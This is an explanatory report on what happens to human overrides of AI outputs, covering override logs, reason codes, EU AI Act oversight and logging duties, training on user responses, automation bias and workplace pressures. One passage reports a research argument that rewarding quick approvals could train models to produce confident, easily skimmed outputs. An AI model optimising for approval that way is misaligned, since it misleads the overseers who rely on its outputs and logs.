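# What happens to human overrides of AI outputs in deployed workflows

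## What an override is and where it can go

Many AI systems make suggestions, such as a drug, a line of code, a credit decision or a robot arm's next movement, and let a person decide whether to follow them. An *override* is a person's decision to reject, change or stop an AI output that would otherwise have stood. The *operator* is the person who works with the system and can override it, for example a doctor, a programmer or a caseworker. Overrides settle individual cases and also leave records that organisations can learn from or use to train new models.

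*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative case in which a 67-year-old with heart failure sees a primary care clinician. An AI platform recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that treatment guidelines favour and that lowers the risk of a hospital stay for heart failure by about 26%. The clinician declines the recommendation and refers the patient to a cardiologist instead, which settles the matter for that visit.

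An override often goes into a database and stays there. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) counted 85,886 comments that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center typed in response to automatic alerts within one year, an average of 239 per alert. They write that efforts to improve such alerts do not usually consider the comments, and that a significant number remain in the archive.

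Sometimes people do review the alerts. Vanderbilt also ran a programme called Clickbusters, in which clinicians and alert specialists took alerts through a ten-step review and cut unnecessary firings by 15%. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier case in which clinicians kept overriding an alert that recommended insulin for emergency patients, leaving comments such as "patient is already on insulin". Investigators found that the clinicians were right and that a logical error had made the alert miss some earlier doses.

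An override can also become training data. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on interaction data from individual subscribers to Copilot, its code-suggestion tool, unless they opted out. The data include outputs "accepted or modified by you". GitHub's list has no separate entry for suggestions that users reject, though a broader entry for interactions with Copilot's features could cover them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' responses to a coding agent into a training signal and releases an improved version as often as every five hours.

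### Accept, modify, reject, intervene

An operator *accepts* an output by letting it stand, whether or not they checked it. They *modify* it by carrying out a different but related action, such as giving the recommended drug at a lower dose. They *reject* it by setting it aside and doing something else, which may have little to do with the proposal. The cardiology referral is a rejection. Modifying and rejecting are both overrides.

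An *intervention* is an override made while an agent or robot is acting, by stopping it or taking over. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Its human oversight rules, in *Article 14*, require providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. A separate clause covers intervening in the system's operation or halting it with a stop button.

A drug recommendation waits on the screen until the clinician answers, so nothing happens to the patient before then. An agent editing files has already done part of its work when the operator steps in, so the operator has to be watching at the right moment. If nobody is watching, the agent's action stands, which counts as an acceptance under the definition above.

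### Control and information

An override works as *control* when it settles the case at hand, and as *information* when it changes how the system, or the people around it, behave in future. These two uses have separate histories. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the "human in the loop" to several traditions. Aviation contributed the idea of a user who must prevent harm, and the debate over autonomous weapons contributed the idea of a user who must authorise serious actions. The idea that a user's responses can train the model came from machine learning. A single click may now have to serve all of these purposes.

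One person can also do both jobs deliberately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a radiologist who overrides particular outputs of a diagnostic system and also reports the pattern of errors to another level of oversight. The radiologist protects the current patient by overriding the output and may protect later patients by reporting the errors.

The AI Act covers control in Article 14 and information in Article 12. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. This general logging duty does not name overrides among those events. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's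 *Article 12* page.

An override can work as control but be poor information about the AI's recommendation. Suppose the clinician in the heart failure case has never started a patient on this drug and does not feel safe doing so. Referring the patient may then be a responsible choice, but the referral is almost worthless as evidence about the recommendation, and it could do harm if someone takes it to mean the drug was wrong. We can judge an override as control by asking whether this patient was better off for it, but judging it as information requires more, above all the reason for it.

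### Training, reward and policy

Explaining how an override changes a model requires three terms. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next action, and it is usually a trained model. The *reward* is a number that the training method assigns to an action as its score. *Training* gradually changes the model's very large set of adjustable numbers to make the average reward as large as possible.

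Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a worked example. Tab is a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Suppose its makers want it to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

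0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

At a 40% chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns 0.15 on average. At 10% it loses 0.15, and staying silent is the better choice. Nobody writes this rule into the model. The training method lets the policy vary its actions at random, observes which of them bring high or low reward, and makes the high-reward ones more likely. (Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also takes account of the size of a suggestion.)

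The reward depends on whether the programmer pressed a key, not on whether the code is correct, so it tracks quality only as far as programmers press the key for good code and withhold it for bad. Some designs explicitly make the corresponding assumption about overrides. *NPO* (2025), which describes a system for large-scale computing operations, classes an override as a "high-confidence misalignment signal", meaning strong evidence that the system did the wrong thing. The assumption has some support there because the feedback is backed by formal escalation and root-cause analysis. A busy clinic usually has no similar process to back up each click.

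### Why an override is not proof of a system error

Singh and colleagues extend their heart failure case to three clinicians who receive the same recommendation. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, finds both in range, and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows that guidelines support the drug, but has never started it without help and refers the patient. A third clinician, early in her career, accepts, as she does with 95% of the system's recommendations. A simple count gives two votes for the recommendation and one against, but only the internist's response is much evidence of whether the recommendation was good.

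The paper sorts overrides by cause. The clinician may know something that is not in the chart, such as that the patient has stopped taking a medicine, or may have the same facts as the system and disagree with its advice. The clinician may also lack time during the visit, need a specialist's approval under a clinic rule, or lack the skill or confidence to carry out the advice. The paper proposes using only disagreement directly to correct the system's criteria for a good recommendation. Missing facts are a mixed case, since the advice may have been sensible given the chart and still wrong for the patient. The scheme is a proposal that grew out of work at a single deployment, and its authors have not yet reported validating it. The paper also acknowledges that clinicians do not label their overrides this way, so someone has to infer the category.

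In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of nursing research, Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception, bad timing or a justified decision, so it isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue or unsafe care. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors who overrode a kidney disease alert left comments that ranged from disagreeing with the advice to deferring to another physician. Many systems ask for a reason code, which the user picks from a list of preset explanations. The code's usefulness depends on the list and on how carefully the user chooses from it.

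### The four combinations

An operator can accept or override an output, and the output can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 800 wrong. Operators override 500 outputs, of which 300 were wrong and 200 were right.

| Invented example | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operator accepts | 9,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
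| Operator overrides | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The *override rate*, the share of outputs shown to operators that they override, is 5%. Three in five overrides were of incorrect outputs, but operators caught only 300 of the 800 errors (37.5%) and accepted the other 500. If each case has only two possible answers, overriding a correct output always produces a wrong one, so 700 cases end with a wrong answer (500 missed errors and 200 mistaken overrides). That is 100 fewer than the 800 there would have been without operators.

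A clinician can override a wrong recommendation and choose something equally wrong, or replace a good one with an equally good alternative. So the table describes the system's output and the operator's response, but doesn't establish how the case turned out.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses "correct adherence" for accepting correct advice and "detrimental adherence" for accepting wrong advice. Rejecting wrong advice is a "corrective override", and rejecting correct advice is a "detrimental override". Accepting wrong advice is also called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice under-reliance, as in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

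Mishra and colleagues could fill in all four cells because they ran an experiment in which three car experts had settled the correct answers beforehand. They asked 240 people to judge, with advice from an AI system, whether used cars were overpriced. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials (wrong advice in 9.7% and correct advice in 20.8%), so about two in three overrides were mistaken. Participants had some sense of when the advice was bad, since they overrode roughly 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. But correct advice was three times as common, because the researchers had fixed the system's accuracy at 75%. The participants were ordinary people with some experience of used cars, so these proportions should not be applied to doctors or bank staff. But in any setting where a system is usually right, even a modest tendency to override correct outputs can produce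 more mistaken overrides than justified ones.

### What the log contains

The *override log* is the stored record of outputs, the operator's responses and any reasons given. In the invented example, it contains the right-hand column of the table (9,500 acceptances and 500 overrides) but not the split between right and wrong.

Very different situations could produce the same log of 500 overrides in 10,000 outputs, a rate of 5%. The system might have made 450 errors, with operators catching all of them and also overriding 50 correct outputs. Or it might have made 2,000 errors, with operators catching 100, missing 1,900 and overriding 400 correct outputs. Telling these situations apart requires *adjudication*, which means determining later, from someone else's review or from the outcome, whether the operator or the system was right. Organisations that adjudicate only the overrides learn how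 many of the 500 were justified, but not how many errors operators missed in the other 9,500 outputs.

Acceptances are also hard to interpret, because the operator may have reached the same answer independently, been persuaded by the system, or clicked without reading. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that even when an experiment records people's own decisions before showing them the advice, nobody can infer whether a person relied on the system if the two already agreed. Most workplace logs don't record that initial decision.

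The count of overrides can be wrong too. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined 382 medication alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The alerts came from fixed rules, not a trained model, but the counting problem is the same. The log listed 200 of them as overridden. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and counted 355. Many physicians had dropped an order after the alert and then issued the same prescription again, which the researchers counted as an override if it happened within 48 hours.

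The chart review also gave counts for all four cells. Physicians followed 13 appropriate alerts and 8 inappropriate ones, and overrode 15 appropriate alerts and 340 inappropriate ones. In 6 cases the panel could not judge the response. The researchers deliberately picked alerts that physicians often override, so these rates are not typical. The counts are also less certain than they look. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers scored 0.47 on whether an alert was appropriate and only 0.28 on whether the physician's response was appropriate. They settled their differences by discussion.

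A training method that rewards every acceptance in the invented example and penalises every override would reward 500 errors and penalise 200 correct outputs. Penalties are misplaced more often than rewards (40% against about 5%), but there are more misplaced rewards in total. Mitchell and colleagues expect misplaced rewards to increase as operators tire. They argue that if developers treat quick approvals as evidence of success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk and have not measured it in a deployed system.

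## What is recorded when someone overrides a system

Suppose a hospital wants to learn from the heart failure referral six months later. The clinician has probably forgotten the visit by then, so reviewers depend on what the software stored at the time. The table lists ten fields that would let them work out what happened. The entries are fictional except for the patient, the recommendation and the referral.

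| Field | Example entry | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case as shown | Age 67, heart failure, kidney test from March | Was the advice sensible on the facts available then? |
| Model version | Release 4.2 | Has a later release already fixed the fault? |
| Output | Start an SGLT2 inhibitor, 10 mg daily | Exactly what did the clinician turn down? |
| Confidence | 71% | Do people mainly override outputs the system rated as doubtful? |
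| Response | Rejected | How often do people override the system? |
| Replacement | Referral to cardiology | How far apart were the operator and the system? |
| Reason | Has never started this drug | Is the override evidence against the advice? |
| Time taken | 40 seconds | Could the operator have read the output? |
| Operator's role | Nurse practitioner, two years in practice | Does the pattern come from the system or from one group of staff? |
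| Later outcome | Cardiologist started the drug six weeks later | Who was right? |

The record of the case must include a copy of the screen as the user saw it, because charts keep changing. If a potassium result arrives in the afternoon, a reviewer who has only the current chart may think the morning's advice was careless. Recording the model version matters most where models change quickly. At Cursor's pace of up to one release every five hours, a 30-day log could mix users' responses to as many as 144 models.

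Reviewers can use the confidence field to pick out the overrides that deserve a second look. If an operator rejects an output that the system rated at 95%, either the operator or the system has probably made a serious mistake. Recording the replacement lets reviewers distinguish modifications from rejections, which a simple count lumps together. The replacement is also useful for training because it shows what to do instead, while a rejection alone rules out only one answer.

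Of these fields, only time taken helps much with acceptances. An operator who accepts a two-page treatment plan after one second can't have read it. Long times are harder to interpret, because the operator may have been thinking or on the phone. The operator's role can show that a problem lies with staff rather than the model. If nearly all rejections of a drug come from people who have never prescribed it, teaching them may help more than retraining the system. The outcome usually arrives later and in a different database, so the record also needs a case number that links it to the outcome.

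Even the response field depends on which click the software counts. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* draws on a trial at 15 primary care clinics, where an alert recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. The alert used fixed criteria, not a trained model. Clicking "accept" only put an order in a basket, and the doctor then had to sign it, save it for later or cancel it. Doctors put the recommended blood test in the basket in 28.2% of firings and signed 32.5% of those orders, or about 9% of firings. A log that recorded only the basket step would therefore show about three times as many orders as doctors signed.

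Doctors can also follow advice without using the alert. In a comparison group, the same alert ran silently, so the doctors never saw it. Doctors who saw it placed and signed matching orders more often (49.9% against 34.6%), and the researchers infer that it may have influenced orders placed elsewhere in the records system. Some logged overrides may therefore involve patients who got the recommended treatment anyway. A log should also record whether anyone saw each output, because counting unseen ones, such as these silent alerts, would make the override rate look lower than it was.

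### Reason codes and their defects

The kidney alert fired 1,243 times for doctors who could see it, and they overrode it 742 times (59.6%). Doctors had to choose a reason from a list for each override. The most common were "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" (283), "will review chart" (188) and "will discuss with patient" (179). These three account for 88% of the overrides, and they postpone the decision without disputing the advice. Doctors chose "will order different dose" 11 times and "other" 81 times.

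The list of reasons had no entry for disagreement. A doctor who thought the patient did not have kidney disease, as one wrote in a comment, had to choose "other" or a reason that did not fit. Doctors could also defer the alert to the next visit, which they did 182 times.

The override rate varies widely depending on which of these choices count as overrides. Counting only "other" and "will order different dose" gives 92 overrides, or 7% of the times the alert fired. Counting every override gives 60%, and adding the deferrals gives 74%. The researchers think that the doctors understood the recommendation and had good clinical reasons to wait. That is plausible, since a single high reading is weak grounds for a new prescription. But some doctors may have picked a polite reason to close a window that blocked their work. The alert appeared as soon as they opened the chart, and one doctor complained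 that it stopped them from starting the visit. "Will repeat the blood pressure measurement" records only an intention, so reviewers need the later chart to find out whether anyone took the reading.

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the lists of override reasons that 10 US clinical sites offered for alerts about drugs that may be dangerous together. The lists contained 177 different reasons in total, ranging from 3 at one site to 100 at another. Many sites offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions.

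The researchers sorted the reasons into 12 categories, and three of these covered 78% of all overrides. Each of the three would be a different lesson for a model:

- "Will monitor or take precautions" accepts the warning and responds to it in another way.
- "Not clinically significant" disputes whether the warning was worth showing.
- "Benefit outweighs risk" accepts that the risk exists but judges the drug worth it for this patient.

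A training set that labels all three as "rejected" loses these differences. In many of the reasons, doctors also promised a later action, such as ordering a monitoring test, which takes a separate step after the alert has closed. In others, they passed responsibility to a colleague, but colleagues often cannot see the reason. A doctor may then believe that someone else is dealing with the risk when nobody is.

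A longer list of reasons may not solve this. With 100 options, a busy doctor may choose the first that looks acceptable, and two doctors with the same reason may choose different codes. A list of three loses most of the detail, but it could at least separate disagreement with the advice from missing facts and bad timing. Free text can record what such a list misses, including faults in the alert itself, but someone has to read it.

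### Rejections inferred from inaction

Coding tools rarely prompt users for a reason, and many don't prompt them for a response either, so the software has to infer one. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open setup, modelled on Cursor's, that uses programmers' responses to train a code-completion model. The developers modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab. It reports a rejection if the user makes any other edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds.

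The programmer may have triggered that rejection because they read the suggestion and found it wrong. They may also have still been reading it, been answering a colleague, or already started typing nearly the same code by hand. The rule also counts a suggestion as accepted when a programmer presses Tab, even if they delete the code a minute later.

The ten-second limit is likely to count against suggestions that take time to read. If programmers want 32% of long suggestions but need more than 10 seconds to decide on a quarter of those, the logged acceptance rate would be 24%. In the earlier example, where a suggestion is worth showing if people accept at least 25%, the average reward would fall from 0.07 to −0.01. Training would then push the model towards withholding long suggestions that were useful often enough to show.

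RLinf reports that its training method raised a small model's average score on the test set from 4.5 to 6.9. The developers did not have enough real users, so they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score each completion from 0 to 10. The improvement is not evidence that the ten-second rule works, because neither average took into account whether a programmer had failed to respond.

Inference can also miss overrides, as it did with the reissued prescriptions in the Seoul emergency department. A longer observation window would catch more of these reversals, but it would also delay the record and include changes unrelated to the original output.

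### When only disagreement takes effort

An interface can make overriding more work than accepting, most obviously by demanding a written reason only from people who disagree. This changes which overrides reach the log. Suppose an operator gains *L* minutes by correctly overriding a wrong output, because there is less to repair later, and loses *L* minutes by overriding a correct one. Writing the explanation takes *c* minutes. If the operator thinks the output is wrong with probability *q*, and cares only about their own time, overriding is worthwhile when

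*qL* − (1 − *q*)*L* > *c*, or *q* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*L*).

An operator who doesn't have to write an explanation overrides whenever the output seems more likely wrong than right. If the explanation takes 4 minutes and a wrong decision would lose the operator 20 minutes, the operator must be more than 60% sure that the output is wrong. If other people bear most of the consequences and the operator would lose only 5 minutes, the threshold rises to 90%. This exaggerates the effect, because real operators also care about patients and applicants. Still, while operators with strong objections will override, those with moderate doubts are likely to accept the output, and in the log their acceptances look the same as agreement.

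The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next. In November 2024 The Guardian reported on training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. According to the manuals, an official who rejects a recommendation must tick boxes and write an explanation, while one who accepts it clicks one button and confirms that they have updated the case in other systems, without giving a reason. Privacy International feared that officials would simply approve what the tool proposed.

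The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on a request for documents about IPIC, reports the Home Office's statement that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation also takes some work, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework system. But that work is part of acting on the case and does not require them to justify their choice.

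The regulator accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, so it did not test how carefully officials check recommendations. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the same regulator in August 2025, concerns how IPIC and a second tool process migrants' personal data.

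The Home Office also says that IPIC "is not trained", so rejections do not automatically change its later recommendations. The unequal effort matters for the people whose cases officials handle, and for anyone who cites a low rejection rate as proof that the recommendations are good. Every year, the Home Office checks a random sample of data from each rule or feature. This check could find bad recommendations that officials accepted, if the reviewers judge each case afresh.

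Requiring people to justify an override may protect patients from careless dismissals if the advice is usually good. The designers of the kidney alert deliberately included this requirement, which they called "accountable justification". Blood pressure improved more among patients whose doctors saw the alert than among patients in the comparison group, and the researchers credit the alert's design, including ideas from behavioural economics. But requiring a justification also makes the log a worse measure of disagreement, and it can push people towards whichever option is easiest. Deferring the kidney alert required no justification, and the researchers suggest that some doctors may have used deferral as a workaround.

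Asking for a brief reason on a random sample of acceptances as well can reduce the imbalance. This takes staff time, but it makes accepting the output a less reliable way to avoid giving a reason, and it provides some evidence about why people agreed.

### What the law requires organisations to log

Under the EU's AI Act, organisations choose most of these fields. Article 12, the general logging duty, sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The European Commission's text of the article lists the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not list what those people concluded, so a log could meet the minimum without recording how often they rejected a match.

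Several other articles affect what happens to the record:

- **Article 14** requires human oversight. The text that activeMind.legal reproduces says overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on outputs too readily. An override log is one possible source of evidence about this, but the article does not prescribe one.
- **Article 15** covers systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs shape the system's future inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Training on overrides can create such a loop, because people can respond only to what the system chose to show them.
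- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to keep the automatic logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*. Other laws can change that period. Six months may be far too short to learn whether a borrower repaid a loan.
- **Article 26** requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to monitor it. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* includes the duty to inform providers "where relevant". A hospital could report a pattern of overrides this way.
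- **Article 72** requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, including data from deployers.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed much of this. Like Article 12, Articles 14, 15, 19 and 26 now apply from December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

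The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk start on the later dates, so the monitoring duty appears to have little practical effect before then. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The template could encourage providers to collect overrides in a consistent form.

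The Omnibus also affects whether organisations can record something missing from the table above, the characteristics of the person whose case it is. An organisation cannot check whether staff override a system more often for one ethnic group if it does not know anyone's ethnicity. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process such sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, though it does not require deployers to do so. For some systems, it also mentions outputs that influence later inputs. Providers and deployers may process the data only if other data would not suffice, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

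Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for federal departments that plan to automate decisions, asks whether people will be able to override the system and whether there will be a process for logging overrides. In the United States, the health department's January 2024 certification rule for health records software was more specific about what to record. The software had to let users give feedback on conventional evidence-based advice and make that feedback exportable with the recommendation, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. The rule did not require this for predictive models, nor did it require the record to include the model version, the system's confidence or the later outcome. In December 2025 the department proposed cutting back the certification programme, including transparency requirements for AI in the same part of the rule.

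### Who may train on the record

A company with a good override log may not have the right to train on all of it. GitHub's opt-out policy for training on Copilot data covers only the individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+), not Business or Enterprise, and excludes any repository (a store of project code) that an enterprise owns. Users who opted out of an earlier data-collection setting stay out unless they choose to join.

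Companies and universities have good reason to want this exclusion because their code may be confidential. In its notice *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, Washington State University tells staff to use Copilot on the university's code only through a Business or Enterprise licence. Exceptions require written approval in advance, and AI training must be switched off. If staff follow the policy, none of their work on that code reaches GitHub's training set.

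The sample therefore over-represents people working on their own projects relative to people working under an employer's rules. Suppose Copilot often suggests adding outside code libraries. Individual users accept 60% of these suggestions, while company developers accept only 20% because their employers must approve each library. If both groups see the same number of suggestions, the true acceptance rate is 40%, but the rate in the training data is 60%. Under the 25% rule from the earlier example, the tool should not show these suggestions to company developers. More data from individual users would not correct the error, because the missing responses are from company developers.

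Opting out may skew the sample further. People who change the setting may be more careful about privacy or security than those who don't, and perhaps more careful about the code they accept. GitHub did not compare the two groups in its announcement, so the direction and size of any bias are unknown.

GitHub had already trained on one source of professional data, interactions from Microsoft employees, and planned to add interactions from its own staff. It reports that the Microsoft data increased acceptance rates in several programming languages. This suggests that one group's responses can improve a tool for others, although GitHub does not say whose acceptance rates rose. Microsoft's developers also share one employer's tools and coding rules, so they are a limited substitute for the many companies whose overrides GitHub leaves out.

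## When people override and when they go along

Whether people override an AI output depends on whether they checked it, what they know, how a mistake would affect them and what they wanted to do anyway. A company could therefore get a skewed picture of its system's errors even if it had the right to train on every response from every user.

A simple formula separates these influences. For a given type of case, let *e* be the chance that the output is wrong and *a* the chance that the operator checks it. An operator who checks overrides a wrong output with probability *h* and a correct one with probability *f*. An operator who doesn't check overrides with probability *r*. Then

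P(override) = *a*[*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*] + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Only *e* measures the system's errors. Skill raises *h* and lowers *f*, while incentives and preferences can raise or lower both together. The interface strongly affects *r*, which is close to 0 for a loan recommendation that stands unless someone objects, and close to 1 for a pop-up warning that doctors close by reflex to continue prescribing. Inattention therefore leads bank staff to accept recommendations and doctors to override warnings.

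In the invented example below, a bank's system makes the same number of errors for salaried and self-employed applicants. Loan officers check fewer of the self-employed cases because the accounts are long, and the officers are also worse at spotting errors in those cases. They never override without checking, so *r* is 0.

| Invented example | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
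| System errors | 100 | 100 |
| Officer checks the output (*a*) | 80% | 40% |
| Officer who checks overrides a wrong output (*h*) | 75% | 50% |
| Officer who checks overrides a correct output (*f*) | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 60 | 20 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 36 | 18 |
| Total overrides | 96 | 38 |

Self-employed applicants are left with twice as many uncorrected errors as salaried applicants (80 against 40), but a developer who treated overrides as errors would conclude that the system was about two and a half times worse for salaried applicants. Equal override counts could also mislead. If officers distrusted the self-employed and overrode 21% of the correct outputs they checked for that group, both groups would have 96 overrides, but about 76 of those for the self-employed would be mistakes.

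### Alerts that doctors close by reflex

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of the warnings that hospital software shows doctors when they prescribe. The average override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Some of this spread comes from the type of alert and some from the setting. In one of the studies, Ahn and colleagues found that doctors overrode 94% of drug interaction alerts in the emergency department but 57% on general wards.

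The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, meaning that people stop reading warnings when there are too many, but a high rate may only mean that doctors are sensibly dismissing bad advice. A rule that fires too easily produces alerts that are both numerous and irrelevant. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients at two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of alerts across inpatients and outpatients. When Park and colleagues reviewed frequently overridden alerts in Seoul, they judged only 7.3% clinically relevant.

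Checking whether doctors treat serious alerts differently can help tell fatigue from good judgement. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from one year at a hospital in Alabama. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The rate was 98.5% when the patient's recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it wasn't. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and select a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default.

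These overrides look reflexive, although the evidence isn't conclusive. Only 9.7% of the alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved related drugs, so many alerts about serious reactions may have been irrelevant too. Whether or not the overrides were reflexive, the log is nearly useless for training a model to recognize which allergy alerts matter, because it contains only 1,074 acceptances.

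### Facts missing from the system

Doctors may also override because they know something the alert's rule doesn't cover. In 70% of the Alabama alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52%, the hospital had given it after recording the allergy. If a patient took the drug last month without trouble, a doctor can reasonably dismiss the warning.

If doctors were overriding alerts because of this knowledge, they should have done so less often when there was no record of earlier use. But they overrode 98.8% of those alerts, against 98.9% of the others. Earlier use may therefore justify many of the overrides without explaining why doctors made them. Some patients with no record of earlier use may have taken the drug elsewhere, which would make the two groups more alike, but probably not enough to hide a large effect.

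An organisation needs evidence from the time of the decision to tell whether missing facts caused an override. A good justification found later in the patient's chart shows that the override was defensible, but the doctor may never have looked at that information before overriding.

### Accepting without checking

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to expose automation bias by planting wrong suggestions, because an ordinary log can't show whether anyone checked an accepted output.

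Researchers built Clover, a tool that suggests one line of code at a time, and analysed how 55 students in a first-year programming course used it. Clover occasionally suggested a line that contradicted what the student was trying to do, such as counting down when the program needed to count up. A student who accepted the line failed an "attention check". The researchers did not tell the students about these checks in advance.

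Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing Tab tended to fail more of the checks. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail fewer checks, but that correlation was only −0.26, which could be chance in a group of 55.

The 0.73 is less impressive than it looks, because students who accept more suggestions of every kind will also accept more planted ones. A better test would compare each student's acceptance rates for planted and ordinary lines. A student who accepts 80% of ordinary lines and 10% of planted ones is checking well, while one who accepts 80% of both is not. Failing the checks was only weakly correlated with performance on the exercise (−0.17), perhaps because students could run their code and repair it.

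Clover also found that after pressing Tab, each student left an average of 17.1 suggestions unchanged and immediately edited 17.7 others. A log that counts every Tab press as an acceptance, as RLinf's setup does, would not record these edits, which followed about half of the Tab presses. When students edited a suggestion, they probably wanted something close to it but not identical.

### Fear of blame

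People may go along with a system because they expect to be blamed for disagreeing with it. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested part of this idea in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, one of which did not mention AI.

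AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if AI had found the abnormality the radiologist missed. Telling them how often the AI made errors reduced this effect. According to Penn State, participants were also more lenient if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if they had disagreed.

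A radiologist who expects this reaction has a reason to accept the AI's positive findings even when they look like false alarms. Another scan takes the patient's time and money but is less likely to end in court than a missed cancer. The override log would then contain too few rejections of false alarms, so the system would look more precise than it is. The experiment measured how the public assigns blame, not what radiologists do, so it supports only the first step of this argument.

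The order of work can affect whether jurors blame the radiologist. In a later experiment, jurors sided with the patient more often if the radiologist had read the images only once, after seeing the AI's result, than if the radiologist had read them twice. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. If one of the readings comes before the AI's result, the log can also record the radiologist's independent opinion.

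### Management targets

Employers can put more direct pressure on staff. The insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict algorithm estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the projected days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%, according to internal documents that the health news outlet STAT obtained. A news report in the AI Incident Database that describes these documents says staff who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

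For example, a case manager with 20 patients whose projected stays average 15 days would have 300 projected days in total. If the target applied to that total, a 3% margin would allow nine extra days. A 1% margin would allow only three, so a case manager who thought one patient needed another week would have to shorten other patients' stays.

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that those decisions follow government criteria and the member's plan terms, and that a lawsuit over the algorithm "has no merit". In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesperson describes the predictions as "estimates only", meant to help with discharge planning.

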